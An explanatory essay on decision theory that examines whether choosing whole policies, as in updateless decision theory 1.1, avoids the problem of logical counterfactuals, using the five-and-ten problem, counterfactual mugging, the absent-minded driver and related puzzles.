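# Choosing whole policies instead of single actions: does it remove the need for counterfactuals?

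## Why a fixed program has trouble asking what it would gain by acting otherwise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person or a firm, but much recent work treats it as a computer program, because one can write out a program in full and reason exactly about what it does.

An action is one of the things the agent can do at the moment of decision, and an observation is whatever information reaches it beforehand. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. A heating controller that can read either "cold" or "warm", and can either fire the boiler or leave it off, has four policies open to it, including the perverse one that heats only when the room is warm. The prior is the probability distribution the agent holds before it takes any observation into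 account. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent takes the action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \text{ if } a)\, U(o)$$

The standard advice is to calculate, for each available action, the expected utility if the agent takes it, and then choose the action with the highest. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, grant that this looks trivial but ask what "if" means here. The agent will take only one of the actions. For each of the others, the formula requires a description of a world in which the agent does something that it does not do.

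### A program that does only one thing

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program, meaning that its source code (the text of its instructions) and its input together fix its output. It must choose between two actions, $a$ and $b$, and $A()$ denotes the action it outputs. Programs can refer to their own source code through a technique called quining, so the agent can reason about itself.

If the program's code makes $A()$ return $a$, then $A() = a$ is a mathematical fact, like the fact that 7 times 8 is 56. But to determine whether $a$ is the better choice, the program has to assign some value to $b$, so it has to reason from the supposition that $A() = b$, which is mathematically false.

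This resembles an old problem about human choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a citizen who votes for X. It is hard to see how the vote was a choice unless the citizen could have voted for Y, and hard to see how they could have if the earlier state of the universe and the laws of physics had already determined the vote. The problem is worse for a program, because we can describe a different physical past without contradicting ourselves, but not a different output from the same code on the same input.

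This difficulty does not arise in much of decision theory, because the agent is placed outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a man playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei can ask what any sequence of presses would produce, since nothing in the game depends on how he reasons. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function that takes her actions as inputs, because which action she takes is itself a fact about the environment.

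Demski and Garrabrant argue that if a method for evaluating actions fails once the agent knows which one it will take, the method never gave a satisfactory account of what the other actions lead to. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will have trouble because they foresee their own behaviour. Real agents may well not know what they will do until they have finished deciding. Standard Bayesian models give probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own code automatically knows its own action, but this is an artefact of the model. A more realistic agent would have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation whose definition it fully knows. However, making the agent uncertain about its own action does not fix the existing methods.

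### Three ways to read "if I did *a*"

The simplest reading is conditional probability. To evaluate an action, suppose you have learned that you take it, and see what else you should then believe. This is the rule of evidential decision theory, and the probability it uses is a ratio:

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

For an action the agent is certain not to take, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. The agent therefore gets no value for the actions it most needs to compare with its own.

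Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do keeps the denominator above zero, but the resulting value may still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad because taking it is evidence of damage, and its consequences hardly affect the calculation.

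In causal decision theory, the "if" is meant to exclude that sort of misleading correlation. We represent the world as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an action $a$, we cut the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, set that node to $a$, and follow the effects along the arrows leading out. Judea Pearl worked out the mathematics of this operation, which he writes $do(a)$. Because the operation separates the action from its causes, we don't need to explain how the agent came to do $a$, so cosmic rays no longer enter the evaluation.

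The drawback is that the action must be a single node. An accurate description of a program running on a machine has no such node, only a great many transistors, so somebody has to choose some of them and label them "the action". This is often easy, but Soares and Fallenstein mention two cases where it may not be: an agent that spreads itself over several machines, and an agent that can overheat, where some actions take more computation to reach than others. In the second case, a model that reduces the agent to one node may leave out the differences in computation that matter.

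A second problem arises when the world contains another copy of the program. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The causal graph has no arrow from one program's action to the other's, so cutting the graph at the first action leaves the second program with some fixed probability $p$ of cooperating. The expected payoff is then $2p$ for cooperating and $3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$ for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for any $p$. But this calculation includes cases in which the same code gives two different outputs, which is impossible. Many decision theorists accept the result anyway because neither player's move affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because a player who knows that the moves must match does better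 by cooperating.

They want a third reading instead, in which the output of the algorithm itself changes, along with everything that depends on it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that introduced updateless decision theory, Wei Dai (2009) considered an agent that has access to its own source code $S$ and receives an input $X$. He asked what follows if $S$ returns $Y$ instead of $Z$ on that input. Any program that calls $S$ with input $X$ will receive $Y$, and so, in effect, will any program that calls a differently written routine that always agrees with $S$. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies therefore make the same choice, and the program compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1.

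A claim of this kind is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. Philosophers also call it a "counterlogical" or "counterpossible". It fits the case of the two copies very well, but nobody has an accepted general method for evaluating one. Dai's post used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs, by some unspecified means, about what each output would lead to. The difficulty comes from the principle of explosion, a rule of classical logic by which a contradiction implies every statement. If $A() = b$ is provably false, then one can deduce from it, by logic alone, both that the agent gets rich and that it gets nothing.

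People do seem able to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a related paper by Soares and Fallenstein, uses the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. We can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if it were true, and that reasoning seems as though it would stay sound even after someone proved P ≠ NP. But it is hard to say why. If one algorithm breaks the laws of logic to produce a different output, which laws does it break, and what happens to the outputs of other algorithms? Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that these questions have answers.

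### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten.

LessWrong's *5 and 10*, a reference page on the forum where much of this literature first appeared, informally describes how the choice can go wrong. The agent reasons, "Suppose I take the five. I always take whatever is worth more, so the five must be worth more, and I should take it." No person would be fooled, but it is hard to write a formal reasoner that is immune to every version of the mistake.

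Demski and Garrabrant give a precise version. Let $U()$ be the payoff, which equals the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent $A()$ is a program that searches for a proof of some statement about its own behaviour, of the form "if $A() = 5$ then $U() = x$, and if $A() = 10$ then $U() = y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This design seems reasonable, because one would expect the search to find no such proof.

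The trouble comes from the meaning of "if … then" in logic. A logical conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Whenever the first part is false, the conditional is true, and logicians call it vacuously true. So if the agent in fact takes the five, the statements "if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 0$", "if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 10$" and "if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 1{,}000{,}000$" are all true.

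Now imagine that the search turns up a proof of this:

> If $A() = 5$ then $U() = 5$, and if $A() = 10$ then $U() = 0$.

The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, as its code directs. This makes the first half of the statement true in the ordinary way and the second half vacuously true, since the agent does not take the ten. The agent has proved nothing false and made no logical error, even though it rejected the ten because of a conditional that is true only as a result of that rejection.

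So far, this shows that the story is consistent, but not that it happens. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to show that this particular program, given enough time to search, does find such a proof and does take the five. They call the proof spurious. More thinking time does not help, because it lets the agent find the proof.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent that settles for good enough might need only a proof that its chosen action yields a utility of at least 7. It relies on one conditional, and the first part of that conditional is true because it describes the action the agent really takes. An agent that maximises must also rely on conditionals about the other actions, which can be vacuous. Aiming for slightly less than the maximum doesn't avoid the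 problem. Fallenstein also considers an agent that abandons a fallback option only if it proves that some other action is better. This agent still compares actions, so the spurious proof works on it too.

The puzzle also arises without proofs. In Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), the agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. It works like a betting market in which traders who bet badly lose money and influence. But a bet on what happens if the agent takes the ten is cancelled when the agent takes the five. A wealthy trader can therefore keep betting that taking the ten would turn out badly, lose nothing, and keep the agent on the five indefinitely. This form of the problem seems more worrying to me because it arises only from an agent getting no evidence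 about what it never does, rather than from an odd feature of logical conditionals.

### The claim about policies

An outside observer who sees a program take the five can easily, and correctly, say that a different program would have done better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this judgment takes a lot for granted. To consider putting a different agent into the problem, the observer must already have divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, and making that division is most of the difficulty.

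Policy selection builds this outside view into the way the agent chooses. An agent using action selection compares the actions available at each decision and takes the best. With policy selection, it instead compares whole policies, picks the best, and takes the action that policy assigns to the observation it has received. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a small change to the usual recipe, replacing actions with mappings from observations to actions. Such agents are updateless, meaning that they evaluate policies using the prior, without first conditioning on the observation. The best-known example is UDT 1.1, Dai's later version of his theory.

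People have drawn two conclusions from this, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one is that an agent that chooses policies never evaluates a single action given an observation, so it doesn't need action counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if it took a given action in a given situation. This is nearly true by construction.

The strong claim is that such an agent consequently needs no problematic counterfactual at all. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) comes near to saying so. The essay is about functional decision theory, a relative of Dai's theory that tells an agent to ask which output of its own decision function would be best, and it notes that the originators of that theory regard logical counterfactuals as an unsolved problem for it. Its own proposal is to treat the environment as a program, Env, that takes a policy as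 input and returns a utility. The agent's task is then

$$\text{Policy}^{*} = \underset{\text{Policy}}{\arg\max}\ \text{Env}(\text{Policy})$$

with no $do$ and no other special operator. In the essay's version of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, Env calls the same policy twice, once for each player. The policy "cooperate" returns 10 and "defect" returns −5. The payoffs for mismatched moves are there in the code, but no policy ever reaches them, and the logical link between the two players needs no theory of its own.

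Env is one form of policy-to-outcome map, the part of a decision problem that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. An agent that has such a map can choose a policy by looking up the outcomes. But the five-and-ten problem shows how the weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. The agent in that problem makes no observation that could vary, so it has only two policies, "take the five" and "take the ten", and because it is deterministic, it will compute only one of them. The value of Env at the other policy is a policy counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if the agent's whole policy were a given one. Whether this is any easier to make sense of than "if $A() = 10$" depends on where the agent got Env.

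## How a policy is chosen and then followed

Suppose for now that the agent already has a policy-to-outcome map. Choosing a policy is then a matter of search. The agent lists the observations it might receive, a set $O$, and the actions open to it, a set $A$. It forms every function from $O$ to $A$, of which there are $|A|^{|O|}$, since each observation can go with any of the actions. It scores each policy $\pi$ by its expected utility under the prior,

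$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{E} P(E \text{ if } \pi)\, U(E)$$

where $E$ ranges over the possible outcomes, and keeps the policy with the highest score, $\pi^{*}$. When an observation $x$ arrives, the agent looks up its entry in that policy, $\pi^{*}(x)$, and does what it finds there.

Take the heating controller with its four policies. Say the room is cold with probability 0.4, and the owner values a sensible response at 1 and a silly one at 0. Heating only when the room is cold scores 1, never heating scores 0.6, always heating scores 0.4 and the perverse policy scores 0. The controller keeps the first, and when it reads "cold" it fires the boiler. (The search can get very big. With ten binary readings in place of one there are 1,024 possible observations and $2^{1024}$ policies, a number with 309 digits.)

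A controller that waited for the reading and then compared its two actions would behave in exactly the same way. This is true whenever the policy has no influence on how probable each observation is, and what follows an observation depends only on the action assigned to that observation. The sum then splits into separate pieces:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{x \in O} P(x)\, EU(\pi(x) \mid x)$$

Each piece contains a single entry of the policy, so the agent can fill in the entries one at a time, and the best entry for $x$ is the best action given $x$. Soares and Fallenstein accept that conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy. They argue that policy selection does better where the two methods differ, because an agent that chooses among all policies can always pick the one that imitates conditioning, while an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the other policies. This is hard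 to dispute when policies are scored under the prior, but it is less obvious that the prior is still the right standard after the agent has observed something.

### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

People often describe Dai's updateless decision theory as if it had always worked by choosing policies, but his first version did not. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions in the same notation. In each, the agent cares about a list of programs, any of which might be the world it lives in, and an outcome $E$ is a list of execution histories, one for each program. The probabilities come from $M$, Dai's "mathematical intuition". With the letters changed to match those above, the two versions are:

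| | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares | Outputs $a$ for the input $x$ it has received | Whole policies $\pi$ |
| Probability of an outcome | $M(x, a, E)$ | $M(\pi, E)$ |
| Score | $EU_x(a) = \sum_E M(x, a, E)\, U(E)$ | $EU(\pi) = \sum_E M(\pi, E)\, U(E)$ |
| What the agent returns | The $a$ with the highest $EU_x(a)$ | $\pi^{*}(x)$, where $\pi^{*}$ has the highest $EU(\pi)$ |

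UDT 1.0 is already updateless, even though $x$ appears in its formula. $M(x, a, E)$ is the probability of $E$ if the algorithm were to return $a$ on input $x$, not the probability of $E$ given that $x$ has arrived. The input only identifies which of the algorithm's outputs is being considered, so worlds in which the agent never receives $x$ keep their full weight.

In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy without using its input. It can therefore do the whole search before it receives anything, and McAllister notes that it never has to calculate another expected utility if it remembers which policy it chose. $M$ is still a placeholder, but it now has to be defined for whole policies instead of single actions.

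### Two copies that must answer differently

Dai had met the underlying problem long before he wrote UDT 1.0. In a mailing-list message, *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002), he retracted an earlier argument because he had forgotten to apply game theory to two copies of one person, whose decisions interacted even though they shared all their preferences. When he wrote UDT 1.0, he assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, because the theory accounts for logical correlations between copies. In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample in a post called *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, together with the correction that became UDT 1.1.

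The counterexample involves two copies of the agent that cannot communicate. One receives the number "1" and the other the number "2", and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The agent cares about the total.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

UDT 1.1 scores these four policies and finds two of them tied at $20. It needs a rule to break the tie, and any fixed rule will do, such as taking the first policy in alphabetical order. Both copies run the same search and apply the same rule, so they arrive at the same policy. They then use different entries in that policy because they received different numbers.

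Under UDT 1.0, the copy that received "1" evaluates what would follow if the algorithm returned A on that input. The result also depends on what the algorithm returns on "2", which isn't specified, so $M$ has to contain an estimate of it. If $q$ is the probability that the other copy answers A, then answering A is worth $20(1-q)$ and answering B is worth $20q$. The two copies differ only in their labels, so a natural estimate of $q$ is one half. Both answers are then worth $10, and both copies break the tie alphabetically, answer A, and get nothing.

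A defender of UDT 1.0 pointed out on the forum that a suitable $M$ would solve the problem by making the first copy certain that the other will answer B, and the second certain that the other will answer A. Each copy then chooses correctly and is right about the other. A critic called this cheating, since the defender had worked out the solution himself and then written it into the agent's intuitions. Both have a point, because UDT 1.0 allows the copies to succeed but doesn't ensure that they will.

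UDT 1.0 can fail even when no policies tie for best, as a variant of the game shows. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets what it asks for unless its counterpart, a simulation of it that sees the opposite result, would ask for a different amount, in which case it gets nothing. "Always ask for $20" is the best of the four policies, and UDT 1.1 chooses it. UDT 1.0 asks for $10 if its prior gives a probability $q$ above two thirds that its counterpart will do so, because then $10q$ is greater than $20(1-q)$. The counterpart reasons in the same way and also asks for $10. The agent's prediction is therefore correct, and checking it would give the agent no reason to change.

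In these games, policy selection avoids a problem with action counterfactuals, which are incomplete without a guess about what the agent does elsewhere. A policy already fixes the agent's behaviour on every input, so a policy counterfactual doesn't need that guess.

### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the best-known argument for ignoring one's observations. Omega, a completely honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin came up tails. Omega now asks you for the $100, and you will never meet it again.

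Only one observation calls for a decision, so there are two policies. Refusing is worth nothing on either side of the coin. Paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars in advance. But once the coin has landed tails, paying means losing $100 and refusing means losing nothing, and no later event will make up the difference. Anyone who had known about the game beforehand could have signed a contract with a penalty for refusing. Nesov closes off this route by stipulating that you hear of the game only after the toss, and then asks whether giving up the money for a merely counterfactual benefit really counts as winning.

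In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai models the problem as a short program with one branch for each side of the coin. One branch runs the agent and deducts $100 if it pays. The other runs a routine that predicts the agent's choice and adds $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay. The agent's utility is the average over both branches, even after the agent learns which branch it is in. $M$ then only has to estimate how strongly the prediction depends on the agent's output. With these stakes, paying is better if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, so Omega can be far from infallible.

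Commenters on Nesov's post objected that one could just as easily imagine a being, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega, and asked why an agent should prepare for one and not the other. The reply is that a policy's score depends on the probability the prior assigns to each situation. If you will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and otherwise play Omega's game, then the paying policy is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and the refusing policy is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is better as long as $p$ is below about 0.33. This answers the objection, but it makes the advice to pay only as good as the prior, which the agent has committed not to improve by updating on what it observes.

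The same structure can arise without any predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which Alice draws a card that is High or Low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is High, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Bob knows how Alice plays. If she always hides her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Her other three policies all let Bob tell the cards apart, so she loses nothing on Low and a dollar on High, an average of 50 cents. Yet when Alice holds a Low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. If she shows her Low cards for that reason, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. It makes refusing to update look much less eccentric, since here refusing amounts to being able to keep a secret.

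In both of these cases, the policy affects what happens after some other observation. A policy can also affect whether the agent makes the observation at all. In a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who can predict an artificial agent has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. A payment of $100 million would deactivate it. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that waits to see the virus and then compares its actions will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million, so the researcher releases it. An agent that compares policies finds that a policy of refusing leads to no virus and no loss.

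The idea that you should act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act is older than Dai's theory. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier, who advocated choosing among global policies in 1994, and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. They add that Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also discuss "binding". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that binding yourself in this sense turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Policy selection aims at the same behaviour without a device to enforce it. The agent facing Omega could keep its $100, but it pays because it decides by looking up the action that the best policy assigns.

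### The absent-minded driver

Policies can also differ from single actions when the agent makes the same observation more than once. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced a driver whose route has two identical-looking motorway exits, and who cannot remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If he has to do the same thing at each exit, the best plan is to keep going, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. He wants to abandon his plan although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are unchanged. If he then infers that he would have left at the first exit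 too, he must conclude that this is the first exit and that he should drive on after all.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and at the moment of action do differ, but that this involves no paradox or inconsistency. Even so, the difference can cost the driver money, as another set of payoffs, which Dai has used in discussion, makes plain. Let the first exit be worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. Allow the policy to specify a probability $p$ of continuing, the same at each exit because the driver cannot tell them apart. He leaves at the first exit with probability $1-p$ and passes both with probability $p^2$, so the policy is worth

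$$(1-p) \times 1 + p(1-p) \times 0 + p^2 \times 2 = 1 - p + 2p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, where it equals 2. The driver should never leave the motorway.

Suppose a driver plans always to leave, and checks the plan by asking whether he should do something different just this once. He knows he is at the first exit, since under his plan he never reaches the second. If he continues here and then follows his plan at the next exit, he gets 0 instead of 1. So the plan passes the check, although it is worth only half as much as the best one. Raising $p$, the probability of continuing, by a small amount does not help either. The policy's value falls as $p$ rises from zero, reaching a low of 0.875 at $p = 0.25$, and does not exceed 1 until $p$ is greater than one half. To find the better plan, the driver has to consider changing what he does at both exits together.

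Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are logically correlated only because his memory is imperfect. The problem involves no copy or predictor. UDT 1.0 can also get this problem right because both exits present the same input. It evaluates what would happen if the algorithm returned "continue" on that input, and this output determines what the driver does at both exits.

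### Coordination or not updating?

UDT 1.1 therefore coordinates the agent's decisions with one another and does not update on observations, two features that are easy to confuse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats whether a theory updates as a separate dimension, so evidential, causal and functional theories can each be updateless or "updateful", which makes six theories in all.

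Counterfactual mugging shows why choosing policies should be distinguished from declining to update. UDT 1.0 pays Omega without considering whole policies. Another agent could observe tails, update on it, and only then compare whole policies. It would give the heads branch a probability of zero, score the paying policy at minus $100, and refuse. An agent pays Omega because it uses the prior, and choosing policies is neither necessary nor enough. In the number-assignment game, choosing a policy is what matters, since UDT 1.0 declines to update and can still fail.

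Nate Soares and Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to this literature, disagreed about how much choosing policies contributes compared with not updating. In a footnote to the main paper on functional decision theory, the theory's originators wrote that they prefer a version that chooses policies but set it aside because it matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. Slepnev thought the footnote was wrong. Soares answered that he knew of no case that needed the change from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 and didn't involve some sort of coordination between agents. He added that much of what he had once attributed to policy selection really comes from not updating. For instance, an agent refuses blackmail because of the effect refusing has in the world where nobody blackmails it, even though its observations rule that world out.

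Slepnev replied that coordination, amnesia and prediction are all the same kind of problem. In the coordination case, two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or button B, and both get $100 if they press different buttons. In the amnesia case, one person wakes up in the red room one day and in the blue room the next, with no memory of the first day, and gets $100 for pressing different buttons on the two days. In the prediction case, one person wakes up once, in one room, and a predictor works out which button they would have pressed in the other. They get $100 if the two buttons differ. The policy "A in red, B in blue" wins the money in all three cases, even though the person in the prediction case makes only one choice.

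Another example in the same discussion does not even have two equally good solutions to choose between. An agent will learn whether some quantity is 0 or 1 and will then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor that knows the agent's code, but not the quantity, estimates the probability of action 1 in each case. Call these estimates $r_0$ and $r_1$. The agent's utility is

$$r_0 - 100(r_0 - r_1)^2$$

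Always taking action 1 gives a utility of 1, and always taking action 0 gives 0. An agent that starts from "always 0" and considers switching to action 1 in just one of the two cases expects a utility of −99 or −100, so it keeps "always 0". An agent that compares whole policies chooses "always 1".

Soares conceded that the footnote's claim about several agents was incorrect as stated. He still held that policy selection matters only when winning requires something like a meeting, before any observations, between all the instances of the agent in the problem. If each instance can do well by deciding on its own after seeing its observation, choosing outputs one at a time is enough. This weaker claim seems right, but in making it Soares concedes most of what Slepnev wanted. If the person in the red room and the person they would have been in the blue room count as two agents, then "several agents"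 includes any problem in which the best response to one observation depends on the response to another, and those are exactly the problems in which choosing a policy could make a difference.

A further criticism comes from a forum user who accepts that UDT 1.1 has these two jobs but doubts that it does the first one well. UDT 1.1 coordinates an agent's instances by having each run the same search and reach the same answer. In practice, one instance may have far more computing power than another, or may be working on a different problem, and then their searches may reach different answers. Unrelated agents sometimes cooperate without being copies of one another. The critic would prefer a single agent's instances to coordinate in the same way, sharing a fixed set of values but not a decision procedure.

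## Problems in which the result of every policy is given

Policy selection is most likely to work without counterfactuals when the decision problem specifies the outcome of every policy. The agent can then score each policy and choose the one with the highest score. This is ordinary maximisation, and the agent never asks what would happen if it did $a$ after seeing $o$.

In a small one-player game, a fair coin lands out of the player's sight. A green light comes on, and the player pulls a lever left or right. If the coin landed heads, the game ends, and the player gets $4 for left and nothing for right. If it landed tails, a white light comes on and the player, who has forgotten the first pull, pulls the lever again. Pulling right both times earns $10, left then right earns $2, and anything else earns nothing.

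The game can be drawn as a tree that starts at the coin toss, branches at every pull, and ends in one of six payoffs. A policy specifies which way to pull on green and which way to pull on white. Crossing out every branch the policy doesn't take leaves one payoff for heads and one for tails, and the policy's value is their average.

| Pull on green | Pull on white | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff |
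|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $4 | $0 | $2 |
| Left | Right | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Right | Left | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Right | Right | $0 | $10 | $5 |

The player should pull right both times. A player who evaluated each pull separately at the lever would have to guess the other one, as in Dai's number-assignment game. The table removes the need to guess because each row specifies both pulls. No row describes something impossible, because the rules cover even the pulls that nobody makes.

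### Game trees as a model of updateless decision theory

Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, proposed games like this as a simplified version of Dai's theory in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). An extensive-form game is a game written out as a tree. At a chance node, fixed probabilities determine the branch, and at a decision node the player picks it. Decision nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an information set. In the lever game, the two green-light nodes, one after heads and one after tails, form one such set, and the two white-light nodes form another. Each information set represents an observation, so a strategy for the whole game is a policy. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility.

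Slepnev was answering Fallenstein's *SUDT*, which describes a problem by listing the possible worlds, the situations in which the agent might have to choose, and a utility for each outcome. He had asked whether this format assumes that every coin toss comes before every action, and what happens if Omega tosses a coin because of something the agent did. A tree can represent such a toss by placing a chance node after a decision.

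Both posts use a puzzle that a forum user called Psy-Kosh invented. In Fallenstein's version, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to name a side of the coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, chosen at random. Everybody wins if every answer matches the side that came up, and otherwise everybody loses.

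The group does best if everyone says "tails", which wins 999 times in a thousand. If everyone says "heads", the group wins only when the coin lands heads, which is one time in a thousand. If $k$ people would say "heads" and the rest "tails", the group always loses on heads, and on tails it loses whenever Omega picks one of the $k$. Yet if Omega asks you, it seems that you should all say "heads". Being asked was certain on heads and had a one in a million chance on tails, so the odds move from 999 to 1 against heads to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, and the others will reason as you do.

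Slepnev treats the million people as one player who makes the decisions in sequence. The resulting tree is enormous, but the best strategy is for everyone to say "tails". He points out that this calculation never uses the probability of being at one node in an information set rather than another. Nobody has to decide how likely it is that they are the one person Omega picked or, in the absent-minded driver problem, that they are at the first exit. The method also gives the right answer in Dai's number-assignment game without special treatment.

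The model does need a ruling on what counts as a strategy. Go back to the driver with his original payoffs of 0, 4 and 1. If he can toss a biased coin at each exit and continue with probability $p$, his plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which reaches 4/3 when $p$ is 2/3. If he can randomise only once, before setting off, between "always leave" and "always continue", he cannot do better than 1. Game theorists call the first kind of plan a behavioural strategy and the second a mixed strategy. Slepnev assumed behavioural strategies. Scott Garrabrant objected in the comments that which of them an agent can use is an empirical question. He imagined Omega simulating a deterministic machine and putting a dollar in whichever of two boxes the machine will not pick. Without an outside source of randomness, the machine can never get the dollar. So the list of available policies is itself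 a fact about the agent, and whoever draws the tree has to know it already.

### The designer's viewpoint

A designer choosing which program to install on a machine is in the position that the table describes. Suppose program P pays blackmailers and program Q refuses them. Both facts hold whichever program she installs. To evaluate installing Q, she only has to imagine herself making a different choice and predict what Q will do. She doesn't have to imagine P giving an output that it does not give.

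This is why the case for a policy of refusing blackmail seems so clear from outside. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even causal decision theory, which recommends that an agent pay once a blackmailer has released a virus, recommends that a designer build agents that refuse.

However, what a designer should choose depends on which machines she can change. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, a designer who writes the program before it is copied determines both moves, so she should make it cooperate. A programmer who can change only one copy, after the copying, should make it defect, because defecting gains 1 whatever the other copy does. Soares and Fallenstein accept both answers.

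Each of these people knows which map to use because they know whose code they are writing. A program already running on one of the machines is not writing any code, so to work out which program it would have been best to install, it still has to decide whether to reason like the designer, who controls both copies, or like the programmer, who controls one. Soares and Fallenstein would have it reason like the designer because the two copies must give the same output. But that is a claim about what the other copy would do if this program's output were different, so adopting the designer's viewpoint still requires a counterfactual.

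### What the map takes for granted

Jessica Taylor, another researcher in this field, prefers counterfactuals about whole policies to logical counterfactuals about single actions, so she has no reason to understate what policy selection can do. Her view is that UDT makes sense for "dualistic" problems, in which someone has already separated the agent from its environment and specified what each policy leads to. Extending it to other problems brings difficulties, and among them she includes the old one about free will and determinism. (Her own proposal is that an agent with a different policy would have had different source code.)

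The lever game is dualistic in this sense. A description of a room with a computer in it is not dualistic if it is written in terms of atoms or transistors. It leaves the agent in the position of Emmy, the character in Demski and Garrabrant. To turn the description into a map, somebody must find the agent in it and decide what counts as an action and what counts as an observation. Soares and Fallenstein say that they assume the sets of actions and observations. Somebody must then find everything else in the room that depends on the agent's policy, which may include a copy of its algorithm that another programmer wrote in a different language or deliberately obscured.

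Dependence can also be partial. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Cooperating is then worth $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.6$, and defecting is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. The calculation is simple, but anyone doing it must first be told that the 80% figure would hold for either move, including the one that the agent never makes. How an agent could learn such figures for itself is a separate problem.

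Abram Demski writes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT makes real sense only when there is a single agent and no logical uncertainty, or at least none that behaves differently from ordinary uncertainty. He credits Slepnev's game trees with showing where this limit lies. Demski thinks the idea of UDT itself stops working where Slepnev says his simplified model does.

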